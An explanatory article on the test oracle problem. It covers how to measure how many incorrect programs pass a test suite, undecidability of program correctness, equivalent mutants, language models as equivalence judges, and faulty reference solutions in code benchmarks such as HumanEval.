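# The oracle problem in deciding that a program is incorrect

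## Incorrect programs, test suites and oracles

In software testing, an *oracle* is any procedure or person used to judge whether a program's behaviour on an input is correct. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both available and trustworthy. A computer can run a program on a million inputs overnight, but a person or another program still has to check each output.

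The oracle problem also arises when people evaluate a set of tests. The tests are supposed to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and the obvious way to find out how many incorrect programs pass is to run the tests on programs already known to be incorrect. But that knowledge also comes from an oracle, which can be wrong. The number of incorrect programs that pass matters because automatic tests now grade student work, rank contest entrants and score the language models that write code. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems from the technology company ByteDance and the group M-A-P, argues that weak tests are part of the reason language models look closer to the best human programmers than they are.

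### Tasks, tests and suites

A *task statement* is the text that tells the programmer or model what the program must do. Here is a short one:

> Given n integers, print the positions of two different elements whose sum is closest to zero.

Contest statements usually add an input and output format, a few worked samples, the permitted range of the data, and limits on time and memory.

A *test* consists of an input and an expected output. For the closest-to-zero task, the input might be the five integers 8, −3, 14, 5, −20 and the expected output "2 4", because the second and fourth elements, −3 and 5, add up to 2, and every other pair has a sum further from zero. A *suite* is a collection of tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes every test.

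Expected outputs mostly come from a *reference solution*, a program that the test writers trust to be correct. For tasks taken from real code repositories, the reference solution is the *gold patch*, the change that the project's own developers made. Some tasks have several acceptable outputs for one input, so the test writers can't compare against a single expected output. They instead write a *checker*, or special judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. They may also write a *validator*, a program that decides whether a test input obeys the constraints in the task statement. *AetherCode* cites research on CodeContests, an older dataset, which found that many test inputs broke the constraints of their own problems and made correct programs fail.

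One incorrect program for the closest-to-zero task picks the two elements with the smallest absolute values, on the theory that small numbers have small sums. On the input above it picks −3 and 5, prints "2 4" and passes. On the input 10, 1, 2, −10 it picks 1 and 2, whose sum is 3, although 10 and −10 sum to zero. This second input is a *counterexample*, a valid input on which the program demonstrably behaves wrongly. If a test suite contained no counterexample, the program would be a *false positive*, an incorrect program that passes.

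### Measuring how many wrong programs pass

The *false-positive rate* φ of a test suite is the share of truly incorrect programs that pass it. To measure φ, one first collects programs labelled "incorrect", which form the *known-incorrect set*. The *labelling oracle* is whatever gave them that label, such as a contest judge or a human reviewer. One then runs the test suite, called the *suite under evaluation*, on every program in the set and divides the number that pass by the size of the set. If 14 programs out of 200 pass, the measured rate is 7%.

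Experimenters can collect incorrect programs, or make them by altering a correct program to introduce a fault. The altered program is called a mutant. Some alterations don't change what the program does, and the result is an *equivalent mutant*, which is still correct. Equivalent mutants are one source of *contamination*, written ε, which is the share of the known-incorrect set that is in fact correct. Contamination can move the measured rate away from φ. Even when ε is zero, the rate can differ from φ because of *selection*, the difference between the incorrect programs that somebody labelled as incorrect and all the incorrect programs of interest.

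*AetherCode* treats each test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect, and evaluates the suites on more than 30,000 human-written solutions to 456 problems, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect solutions per problem. It reports the *true positive rate* (TPR, here written τ), which is the share of correct programs that pass, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of incorrect programs that fail. Both were 100%, so the measured false-positive rate, φ = 1 − TNR, was zero.

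Automatic generation alone did not bring the rate to zero, so the makers recruited 67 competitive programmers to write further tests designed to make the collected wrong programs fail. Because the same programs later served to score the tests, the zero rate shows that the tests caught the programs they were written to catch. It is much weaker evidence about how they would handle new wrong programs. Some of the sets are also small. Even if a suite had been written without reference to these programs and had a true φ of 14%, it would still reject all of 20 independent wrong programs about one time in twenty. The makers seem aware of this. They grant that a perfect score may not guarantee much on problems with fewer than 50 incorrect solutions, and they had a team of contest medallists audit every suite by hand.

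A test suite is itself a kind of oracle, since it gives verdicts on programs, and the measurement compares those verdicts with the labelling oracle's. If the same suite served as both, every program labelled incorrect would have failed it, so the measured rate would be zero however bad the suite was. The labelling oracle therefore needs information that the suite under evaluation does not contain.

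### The test oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term "oracle" in 1978. In 1981 Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". Michael Bolton's DevelopSense post *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (2015) quotes this passage and disputes it. Howden's examples are tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the design or the requirements. The list is loose, since an informal description gives no verdict until a person reads it and decides whether the output is correct.

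In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker used the term "non-testable" for programs for which nobody has an oracle. Her chief example was a program that people write to learn an answer they don't already know. As a workaround, she and Davis proposed the *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of the program that another team writes independently, perhaps in another language. If the two versions disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also agree because both are wrong in the same way.

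Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be sure that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's post gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, when every cosine lies between −1 and 1. Likewise, a tester can tell that a program for the closest-to-zero task is wrong if it prints position 9 for a list of five integers, without finding the best pair. "Incorrect" is therefore an easier label to defend than "correct", which no number of passed tests can prove, because a single counterexample is enough. But someone still has to find the counterexample, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether one exists.

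Barr and colleagues make the idea precise. Their oracle D is a partial function from a record of what the tester did and how the program responded to the values true and false. "Partial" means that D may have no verdict on some records. They set beside it an imaginary oracle G, the *ground truth*, which always has a verdict and is always right; outside trivial cases nobody can know it. For a record *a*, the oracle is then

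- *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts really is right;
- *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that really is right.

An unsound oracle produces what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on Cem Kaner's website, calls misses, where the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong. An incomplete oracle produces false alarms. With a labelling oracle, a false alarm puts a correct program into the known-incorrect set and so contributes to ε. A miss keeps an incorrect program out of the set, and if the programs kept out are of a particular kind, such as the subtly wrong ones, the set no longer resembles incorrect programs in general.

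The survey sorts oracles by where their information comes from. A *specified oracle* checks behaviour against a formal specification. DAISTS, an early system of this type, checked data structures against equations, such as the rule that pushing an item onto a stack that isn't full and then popping it restores the original stack. A *derived oracle* takes its information from another artefact, such as the program's previous version, whose outputs the new version must reproduce. This comparison takes little effort but cannot detect faults that the previous version already had. An *implicit oracle* relies on knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, for example that a crash is an error, though a tool built to provoke crashes may be working correctly when it crashes.

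Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern specified oracles, 245 derived ones and 76 implicit ones. The remaining 56 deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. People also make mistakes. The survey cites an experiment by Staats and colleagues in which people checked invariants, conditions that a program should always satisfy, that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of Java programs. The participants misclassified half of the incorrect invariants.

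Language models have since joined the list. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a model either writes the oracle or acts as one, and found that just over half of these oracles reach a verdict without a specification. Most of the sources of information they describe have a counterpart in the older survey, but one is new: the model's own knowledge, held in its weights, where nobody can inspect it. Their main argument is that two identical checks may deserve different amounts of trust, because one encodes a written requirement and the other encodes a model's guess. They would ask what can be cited in support of any verdict, which is a good question to ask of a label too. Mughal and Bilal note that they are ranking the grounds for verdicts, not measured error rates, and that a bad specification can be worth less than a well-tested reference solution.

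### Three meanings of "incorrect"

An oracle can be wrong only if there is a fact about whether the program's behaviour is correct. Bolton's post holds that an output is correct or incorrect only relative to some model, theory or principle. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, come to a similar view from industrial practice at Meta. Much of the literature assumes that a software system has a single ground truth, which they call unreasonable because engineers may disagree about the right behaviour. They nevertheless assume agreement for the purposes of their definitions, and suggest that in practice the author of a code change can decide.

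When people disagree about whether a program written to a task statement is incorrect, they are usually using the word in different senses. They may mean that the program contradicts the written statement, that it contradicts what the statement's author intended, or that the official judge (the system whose verdict counts in the contest or course) rejected it. The three mostly coincide, which is why people use one word for all of them.

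An exercise's written statement and its tests can disagree even about a rule as simple as the one for leap years, which Mughal and Bilal use to explain oracles. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, but 2000 was. Suppose a teacher sets this rule as an exercise but forgets the exception for 400, and writes: "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and not divisible by 100." The official judge tests the years 1996, 2000 and 2023 against the answers yes, yes and no, which the teacher copied from a calendar.

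A student who knows the calendar submits a program with the full rule. It answers "yes" for 2000, which contradicts the written statement, but it does exactly what the teacher intended, and the judge accepts it. Two classmates submit other programs, and the verdicts on all three are as follows.

| Program | By the written statement | By the teacher's intention | By the official judge |
|---|---|---|---|
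| Full calendar rule | incorrect | correct | accepted |
| Divides by 4 and not by 100 | correct | incorrect | rejected |
| Divides by 4 | incorrect | incorrect | accepted |

No two columns match. Suppose that these are all the programs there are, and consider the false-positive rate φ for the judge's three tests. By the written statement, two programs are incorrect and both pass, so φ is 100%. By the teacher's intention, two are incorrect and one of them passes, so φ is 50%. By the judge's verdict, only one is incorrect and it fails, so φ is 0%. The false-positive rate therefore has no value until someone defines "incorrect", and when the labels come from a judge, the judge's definition applies by default.

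### The false-positive rate and the wrong share among passing programs

Even with the meaning fixed and every label right, people confuse φ with the *wrong share among passing programs*, written w below, which is the share of passing programs that are incorrect. Both fractions have the number of incorrect programs that pass as their numerator, but the denominator is the number of all incorrect programs for φ and the number of all passing programs for w.

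The difference can be very large. For example, the same suite, with φ = 10% and τ = 95%, might be run on 1,000 programs from a beginners' class, most of them wrong, and on 1,000 from strong contestants, most of them right.

| | Beginners | Strong contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Incorrect programs | 900 | 100 |
| Correct programs that pass | 95 | 855 |
| Incorrect programs that pass | 90 | 10 |
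| False-positive rate φ | 90/900 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Wrong share w | 90/185 ≈ 49% | 10/865 ≈ 1.2% |

Among the beginners a pass is worth little more than a coin toss. Among the contestants it is nearly conclusive, with the same tests and the same φ. In general, if c is the share of correct programs among all those submitted,

w = φ(1 − c) / (φ(1 − c) + τc).

The beginners' suite would need a φ of about 0.12% for their passing programs to be as trustworthy as the contestants'. The example also uses the same φ for both groups, which assumes that their wrong programs are equally easy to catch. Strong contestants' wrong programs are probably subtler, in which case φ would differ between the columns.

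An author deciding whether to add tests needs φ, which does not depend on how many correct programs are in the sample, while a reader looking at a table of tasks that a model has "solved" needs w. Papers call both quantities "false-positive rate", so readers have to check the denominator to tell which one a figure refers to.

The term "positive" also has two opposite meanings in this literature, a pass or an alarm. In *AetherCode*, a positive is a program that passes, so a false positive is an incorrect program that passes. Harman and colleagues treat a test as a detector of faults, so a positive is a failure and a false positive is a test that fails when it should have passed.

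| What happens | A pass is the positive | A failure is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program passes | true positive | true negative |
| Correct program fails | false negative | false positive |
| Incorrect program passes | false positive | false negative |
| Incorrect program fails | true negative | true positive |

Much of the testing literature follows the right-hand column because a test that fails on a correct program wastes engineers' time, and engineers who lose enough time this way stop using the tool. From here on, "false positive" means an incorrect program that passes, as in the middle column.

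Harman and colleagues define a test's recall by the occasions on which it should fail, so a test with perfect recall fails on all of them. For a whole suite, recall is 1 − φ. They maintain that nobody can measure recall directly, because that would require perfect knowledge of the expected behaviour. It can only be estimated, either by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch, or by counting the faults that escape into released software, which gives only a lower bound on the number missed.

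## Why no general procedure can decide whether a program is incorrect

Even knowing the right output for every input would not be enough to measure recall directly. Someone would still have to find out whether a given program produces those outputs, and a short proof shows that no single procedure can do this for all programs.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes. For example, "prints 0 for every input" is semantic, but "contains a loop" is not. A semantic property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property, where deciding means correctly answering yes or no for every program in finite time. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worded it as "no nontrivial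 class is completely recursive" and explained complete recursiveness as, intuitively, decidability. If some programs solve a task and others don't, correctness for that task is a non-trivial semantic property, so the theorem covers nearly every task anyone would set.

The theorem rests on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program M ever stops when given an input w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for every M and w. Suppose one did, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. Given its own text, D therefore stops exactly when H answers that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

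Correctness inherits this limit even for a task as dull as "Given a whole number x, zero or larger, print 0." For any M and w, a programmer can write the following program P:

1. Read x.
2. Simulate M on input w for x steps.
3. If M has halted by then, print 1. Otherwise print 0.

If M never halts on w, P prints 0 for every x and is correct. If M halts after 5,000 steps, P prints 0 for every x up to 4,999 and 1 from there on, so it is incorrect. P is therefore incorrect exactly when M halts on w. Building P from M and w is mechanical, so a general procedure for deciding whether programs are incorrect could be applied to P to decide whether M halts on w, which Turing proved no general procedure can do.

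P always terminates because it simulates only x steps, so deciding correctness is impossible even among programs that always terminate. The textbook proof of Rice's theorem does not show this, because it uses a program that first runs M to the end and so may never terminate.

For example, let M go through the even numbers from 4 upward and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since 1742, implies that M never halts. P is then a correct solution to "print 0" exactly when the conjecture is true. Computer searches have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so P would pass any test that a judge is likely to run, and nobody can currently label it. Somebody may still prove or refute the conjecture, which would settle the label. The theorem rules out a single procedure that labels every program correctly,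 but it doesn't make the status of any one program unknowable.

### Refuting a program and certifying it

If P always terminates and the right outputs are available, a tester can run P on 0, 1, 2 and so on, compare each output with the right one, and stop at the first mismatch. This search finds a counterexample in finitely many steps whenever there is one. If P is correct, however, the search never ends, and no number of matching outputs justifies stopping.

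The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* distinguishes a *decision method*, which halts on every input, from a *recognition method*, which must return true for the things it recognises but may run forever on the rest. For programs that always terminate, searching for a failing input is a recognition method for incorrectness. Correctness can't have a recognition method, because a tester could then run both methods side by side until one returned true, and the pair would be a decision method, which cannot exist.

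No formula can calculate, for every program, a number of tests that would be enough to show whether the program is correct. If such a formula existed, a tester could run that many tests and declare the program correct if all of them passed. This would be a general procedure for deciding whether a program is incorrect, and no such procedure exists.

If programs may run forever, even searching for incorrectness is unreliable. Consider a program Q that ignores x, simulates M on w until M halts, and then prints 0. Q is correct exactly when M halts on w. If Q is incorrect, it prints nothing, so a tester never sees a wrong answer. After an hour, the tester can't distinguish it from a program that will print 0 in the second hour. A method that recognised every incorrect program would therefore recognise the machines that never halt. Running a machine recognises those that do halt, so the two methods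 together would again solve the halting problem.

The tester can still catch every wrong output by interleaving the runs, so that a run that hangs doesn't block the others. They run one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three on each of the first three, and so on. This doesn't catch failures to answer, however. Contest judges avoid that problem with a time limit. A program that hasn't answered after, say, two seconds counts as wrong, and judges can check this by timing the run.

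### Contest problems have finitely many inputs

Correctness is decidable when a contest statement limits both the running time and the size of the input, because a judge could in principle run the program on every permitted input, stop each run at the time limit, and check every output. The undecidability argument doesn't cover this case because its reduction needs infinitely many values of x. With a bound on x, the correctness of P is decidable.

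The procedure is only too expensive to carry out. Suppose that the statement of the closest-to-zero task allows up to 200,000 integers, each within a billion of zero. Every element then has 2,000,000,001 possible values, and the number of lists of full length is

2,000,000,001²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹'⁸⁶⁰'²⁰⁶.

Even lists of three integers number about 8 × 10²⁷. A judge who ran a billion of them per second would need about 250 billion years, roughly eighteen times the age of the universe. The obstacle here is the time needed to run them all, not undecidability.

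Some methods reason about many inputs at once, but none is known to be always fast. For example, a program might read 200 bits, evaluate a logical formula on them and print the result. It behaves like a program that always prints 0 exactly when no setting of the bits makes the formula true, and every known method of checking this takes exponential time on some formulas.

A person who reads the code often finds a counterexample at once. One wrong program for the closest-to-zero task initially sets its best sum to one billion and replaces it only when it finds a sum closer to zero. If every pair sums to a billion or more in absolute value, the program never updates this value and prints "0 0". The list 600,000,000 and 700,000,000 exposes the fault. But a list of n integers drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range exposes it with probability about 4¹⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for two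 integers, one in 262,144 for ten, and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for a hundred. A labelling oracle that relied on long random lists would label this program correct and leave it out of the known-incorrect set.

### Faults that change nothing

Undecidability affects the labels most directly when experimenters create incorrect programs by mutation, because someone must then distinguish the faulty mutants from those that behave the same as the original program.

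The simplest program for the closest-to-zero task tries every pair. An outer loop takes *i* from 1 to n − 1, and an inner loop takes *j* from *i* + 1 to n. If a mutation tool changes the outer limit to n − 2, the program never tries the last two elements together, so it gives a wrong answer whenever they are the only best pair. If the tool instead changes the limit to n, the outer loop runs one extra round, in which the inner loop does nothing because its starting value, n + 1, is already past the end. This second mutant is equivalent to the original and therefore correct.

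In general, equivalence is no easier to decide when two programs differ in a single place. For example, if a tool changes the 1 in the third step of P to a 0, the mutant always prints 0, so it is equivalent to P exactly when M never halts.

In 1982 Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin proved that a procedure for deciding whether programs are equivalent would yield a procedure for generating adequate test data, and vice versa, and that in general neither exists. Test data are adequate for a set of mutants if they expose every mutant that is not equivalent to the original program. It is simple to show that each procedure yields the other if all the programs terminate. Once the non-equivalent mutants are known, a search for an input that exposes each one will always succeed. Conversely, if a suite is guaranteed to expose every non-equivalent mutant, then its false-positive rate on mutants is zero and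 any mutant that passes is equivalent, so the suite can be used to check the mutants' labels without error.

### How common equivalent mutants are

The literature often says that 4 to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the rate in "real-world development scenarios" and credits it to *Overcoming the Equivalent Mutant Problem* (Madeyski, Orzeszyna and colleagues, 2014). Madeyski and colleagues ran a mutation tool called Judy on four open-source Java libraries. A mutant is *killed* if it fails at least one of the library's own tests and *live* otherwise. Equivalent mutants are always live, so they drew 50 live mutants at random from each library and judged by hand whether each was equivalent. Applying the share found in each sample to all of that library's live mutants gives the estimates in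 the last column.

| Library | Mutants | Live mutants | Equivalent in sample of 50 | Estimated equivalent share of all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 1,112 | 661 | 33 | 39% |
| Commons IO | 5,983 | 972 | 13 | 4% |
| Commons Lang | 17,833 | 4,973 | 12 | 7% |
| Commons Math | 21,691 | 4,974 | 11 | 5% |

The column matches both ends of the range, with three libraries at 4 to 7% and one, Barbecue, at 39%. Barbecue is the smallest of the four, and with 50 judged mutants, sampling error alone puts its share anywhere from about 31 to 46%. The high share is also surprising because Barbecue's 21 tests cover only half of the branches in its code. A weak suite should miss many real faults, which would lower the share of equivalent mutants among the live ones. Perhaps more changes to Barbecue's code are harmless, or perhaps the judges made mistakes. Either way, 39% is a poor default for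 other projects. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 15% as typical of tools that mutate by fixed rules.

The share of equivalent mutants is much larger among live mutants. Madeyski and colleagues cite a study by Schuler and Zeller, who judged 140 live mutants from seven Java programs and found 45% of them equivalent. A test suite can kill only non-equivalent mutants, so as a suite improves, equivalent mutants make up a larger share of those still live, reaching 100% for a perfect suite.

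Failing to identify equivalent mutants distorts measurements, as two formulas in Madeyski and colleagues' work show. Let K be the number of killed mutants, T the total and E the number of equivalent ones. The *mutation score* is K/(T − E), and the *mutation score indicator* is K/T. One minus the score is φ for the mutants. An experimenter who treats every mutant as wrong measures one minus the indicator instead, which is too high, at 59% rather than about 33% for Barbecue. Madeyski and colleagues grant that real projects often have to settle for the indicator because finding E takes too long. Schuler and Zeller needed 15 minutes per mutant on average. At that pace, one person would need 31 working weeks to assess the live mutants of Commons Math.

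Automated techniques can detect some equivalent mutants. Madeyski and colleagues reviewed 17 techniques, and the most effective one for detecting equivalent mutants outright, which uses mathematical constraints, found 48% of them. Such techniques are right when they report equivalence but can never find every case. Other techniques only suggest whether a mutant is equivalent. For example, a mutant that changes which parts of the code the tests reach has a 75% chance of being non-equivalent.

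A third approach is to put two faults into each program, which produces fewer equivalent mutants because a harmless change usually comes with a harmful one. With the best version of this method, Madeyski and colleagues found only 4 to 6 equivalent mutants in each sample of 50. But in all four libraries, the tests killed a larger proportion of the double mutants than of the single ones, which suggests that the double mutants were easier to catch. Using double mutants therefore reduces contamination but worsens selection.

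### Language models as judges of equivalence

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge if a mutant is equivalent to the original code in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*. They used 3,302 labelled pairs of original and mutated code in Java and 1,088 in C, and randomly split each set in half for training and testing. Their main measure is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two classes, equivalent and non-equivalent, and averages the two results.

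When asked without examples to answer only yes or no on whether mutants were equivalent, GPT-4 scored 53.6% in Java and 19.4% in C. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would score about 46% and 14%. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4 recognised about 9% of the equivalent mutants in Java and 5% in C, and called nearly all the other mutants different. The test used the June 2023 version and gave it no room to reason before answering, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

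Much smaller models did far better after training on the labelled half. UniXCoder reached 86.6% in Java, which corresponds to recognising 64% of the equivalent mutants and mislabelling 9 of 1,401 real faults as equivalent. CodeT5+ reached 91.6% in C. It recognised 97% of the equivalent mutants but also mislabelled 11 of 91 real faults as equivalent, so an experimenter who relied on it would have removed those 11 incorrect programs from the known-incorrect set. Both scores probably overstate the models' performance, because the random split put mutants of the same 19 Java and 18 C programs into both halves.

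Shu and colleagues also tried an older method that compiles both versions and compares the machine code. It scored only 10% in C, but they counted every pair that failed to compile as an error. The method is more useful for cleaning up labels than its score suggests, because identical machine code is practically a proof of equivalence.

At Meta, Foster and colleagues used the model Llama 3.1 70B both to write mutants that imitate privacy faults in Kotlin code and to judge whether each mutant was equivalent to the original. To check the judge, they examined by hand 381 mutants that had passed the existing tests and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. When they counted the judge's "unsure" answers as "equivalent", 79% of its "equivalent" verdicts were right (precision), but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants (recall).

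Comments caused many of the misses. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had only added a comment, such as a note that it was introducing a bug. Comments like this can lead the judge to conclude that something has changed. When a simple program first stripped the added comments and discarded identical copies, the precision and recall of the whole system rose to 0.95 and 0.96. Foster and colleagues don't credit the judge for this, because the remaining mutants were mostly easy. The human assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381.

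They also counted a mutant as different if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never reached an output. This is reasonable for their purpose of generating tests for small units of code. But if "incorrect" means producing a wrong output, some of the mutants they counted as different are correct programs, so 36% understates the share of correct programs in their sample.

Their system doesn't depend on the judge in the end, because engineers see only tests that kill a mutant, and a killed mutant comes with a counterexample. Anyone assembling a known-incorrect set can adopt the same rule and admit a program only with a counterexample. ε is then zero, as long as the expected outputs are right. But the rule excludes wrong programs for which nobody found a counterexample, and the suite under evaluation would likely miss those too.

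### Formal proof as an oracle

A proof can cover all 10¹'⁸⁶⁰'²⁰⁶ lists at once. It needs a formal specification, which for the closest-to-zero task could require that the output positions *i* and *j* satisfy

*i* ≠ *j*, and |aᵢ + aⱼ| ≤ |aₖ + aₗ| for all *k* ≠ *l*.

The proof for the program that tries every pair shows that, after each round of the loops, the stored pair is the best of those tried so far. This is true after the first pair, and it stays true because the program replaces the stored pair whenever a new one is better. When the loops end, every pair has been tried, so the stored pair is the best one. The argument is the same for a list of any length. For the faulty program that starts its record at one billion, the proof fails at the first step, because after the first pair the record may still hold a value that belongs to no pair.

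Software can check such a proof once a person or another program has supplied it. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because some correct programs can't have a proof in a given formal system. A computer could list all the system's proofs, so if every correct program had one, the listing would be a recognition method for correctness, which is impossible.

In Barr and colleagues' terms, a verifier that accepts only proved programs is sound with respect to its specification but incomplete. A failed proof attempt therefore doesn't justify labelling a program "incorrect", since the prover may fail on a correct program. For a set of known-incorrect programs, proof is most useful for removing programs, because a proof that a mutant behaves like the original permanently rules it out.

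A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which people write and can get wrong. Suppose the author of the specification above forgets both conditions that the positions must differ. For the list 0, 5, 7, the specification then requires the output "1 1", because the first element added to itself gives zero. A program that also pairs each element with itself meets this specification, and a verifier could certify it. The correct program prints "1 2" and cannot be proved correct, because it violates the specification. The incorrect program would be labelled correct on the basis of a valid proof, and the correct program would be labelled incorrect. To discover the omission, someone has to compare the specification with the task statement, or try it on a small list and notice that the answer uses one element twice.

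## Reference solutions that are themselves wrong

A counterexample justifies the label "incorrect" only if the expected output is right, and in most datasets nobody has checked each expected output. The test writers generate inputs, use a validator to discard those that break the task's constraints, run the reference solution on the rest, and record what it prints as the expected output. This produces hundreds of tests per task with little effort, but one fault in the reference can make many expected outputs wrong.

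### What a disagreement proves

*Differential testing*, like a pseudo-oracle, compares the outputs of two programs on the same inputs. A disagreement shows that the programs differ, but not which one is wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Beyond the Verdict* and ask for stronger evidence, namely a valid input on which the program fails under the task's own judging rules. Their judge still uses a reference solution to check whether the program fails, so this evidence can be wrong if the reference is wrong.

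Suppose the reference for the closest-to-zero task is a Java program that tries every pair, squares each sum to remove the sign, and keeps the pair with the smallest square. It stores the squares as 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. The square of 46,341 already exceeds this limit. Java then subtracts 2³² (4,294,967,296) until the result fits, which can turn a large square into a negative number.

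On the input 1, 2, 50,000 the right output is "1 2", because 1 and 2 add up to 3, whose square is 9. The sum of 1 and 50,000 is 50,001. Its square, 2,500,100,001, overflows to −1,794,867,295, which is less than 9, so the reference prints "1 3".

The table shows the labels that three programs receive if this input decides the matter.

| Program | Output | In truth | Label from a correct reference | Label from the overflowing reference |
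|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, 64-bit integers | 1 2 | correct | correct | incorrect |
| Keeps the largest square, 64-bit integers | 2 3 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Same method, 32-bit integers | 1 3 | incorrect | incorrect | correct |

A correct reference gives all three programs the right label. The faulty reference mislabels the correct program, and it mislabels an incorrect program only if that program makes the same mistake as the reference. The correct program in the first row therefore adds to the contamination ε, while the incorrect one in the third row never enters the known-incorrect set. The reference author's mistake is likely to be common among other programmers, so the set may lose many such programs.

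A faulty reference solution can reject an incorrect program because of an input that the program handles correctly. The program that picks the two smallest absolute values correctly prints "1 2" on this input, but the faulty reference labels it incorrect. The program is incorrect, but because it fails on other inputs, such as 10, 1, 2, −10. Anyone who rechecks the label against the recorded "counterexample" will see a correct output and may wrongly conclude that the program is correct.

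A reference that fails often is easy to detect. If the tests contain many numbers near a billion, most of the squares overflow, the reference picks pairs almost arbitrarily, and every correct program fails, so somebody will investigate. A fault that only an unusual input triggers can go unnoticed for years.

### Faulty references in HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021, each with a reference solution and, on average, fewer than ten tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to each task. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asks for new inputs, about 30 per task. It then alters these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has a thousand inputs or an hour has passed. The resulting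 suites, called HumanEval+, average 775 tests per task.

Two correct programs may behave differently on an input that the task doesn't allow. For instance, in the closest-to-zero task, a list with one element has no pair, so one program might print "0 0" and another might crash. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions on the inputs of 83 tasks, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

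The EvalPlus team also wrote its own solution to every HumanEval task and compared the outputs with those of the original reference. Eighteen of the references (11%) were faulty. Ten had bad logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. Even if its outputs are right, a slow reference lets slow programs pass, because EvalPlus allows each program twice the reference's running time or 50 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

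The comparison alone could only show that two solutions differed, so Liu and colleagues had to judge which one was at fault. Their published example leaves little doubt. The task is to decide whether a date is valid, and the reference contains the line

`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False`

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the line rejects every date whose day is above 30, whatever the month. The program therefore rejects 31 December 1999 as invalid. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed this. Liu and colleagues wrote on their conference poster, "A bracket is needed!" Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` makes the rule apply only to the four months listed.

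If EvalPlus had taken its expected outputs from this reference, the new test for 31 December would have required "False" and failed every correct program. HumanEval+ avoids this because it uses the rewritten solutions. These may also have faults, but comparing them with the originals would reveal only the faults that the two sets don't share.

Newer collections have similar problems. For *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 200,000 contest tasks with solutions and tests, then checked a random 150 by hand. They judged 10% of the task statements to be ill-defined and 12.7% of the reference solutions to be wrong, about the same share as in HumanEval. The expected outputs were also wrong for 12.7% of the tasks. In 94% of these cases, the task asked for a function and specified no printed output, so the system recorded an empty expected output. A simple filter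 now removes such cases. The audit covers the makers' own synthetic tasks, so it is weak evidence about error rates in benchmarks that people wrote.

### Majority voting as a substitute

Wu and colleagues had no trusted solution for a newly invented task, so they ran several candidate programs on each input and took the most common output as the expected one. They then chose the candidate that best matched these outputs as the reference, giving more weight to larger inputs. They set aside half of the tests for confirmation.

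Voting extends Weyuker and Davis's pseudo-oracle from two programs to many, and it works very well if the programs make their mistakes independently. Suppose three programs are each wrong on 10% of inputs. At least two of them are then wrong together on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of inputs, and more programs would push this rapidly towards zero. If all three are wrong on the same 10% and print the same wrong output, the vote is wrong on 10% as well, and adding programs of the same kind changes nothing.

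Wu and colleagues tested the quality of the voted outputs on 500 tasks from TACO-verified, a set of real contest problems whose expected outputs had been checked. They kept 20 tests per task and had the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 write the solutions.

| Solutions voting | Wrong expected outputs | AtCoder tasks only | CodeChef tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.61% | 5.25% | 7.20% |
| 8 | 5.27% | 5.00% | 7.20% |
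| 16 | 4.87% | 3.39% | 7.20% |

The 5.27% is the share of expected outputs that are wrong. Wu and colleagues call it a "false-positive rate", but it is a different quantity from φ.

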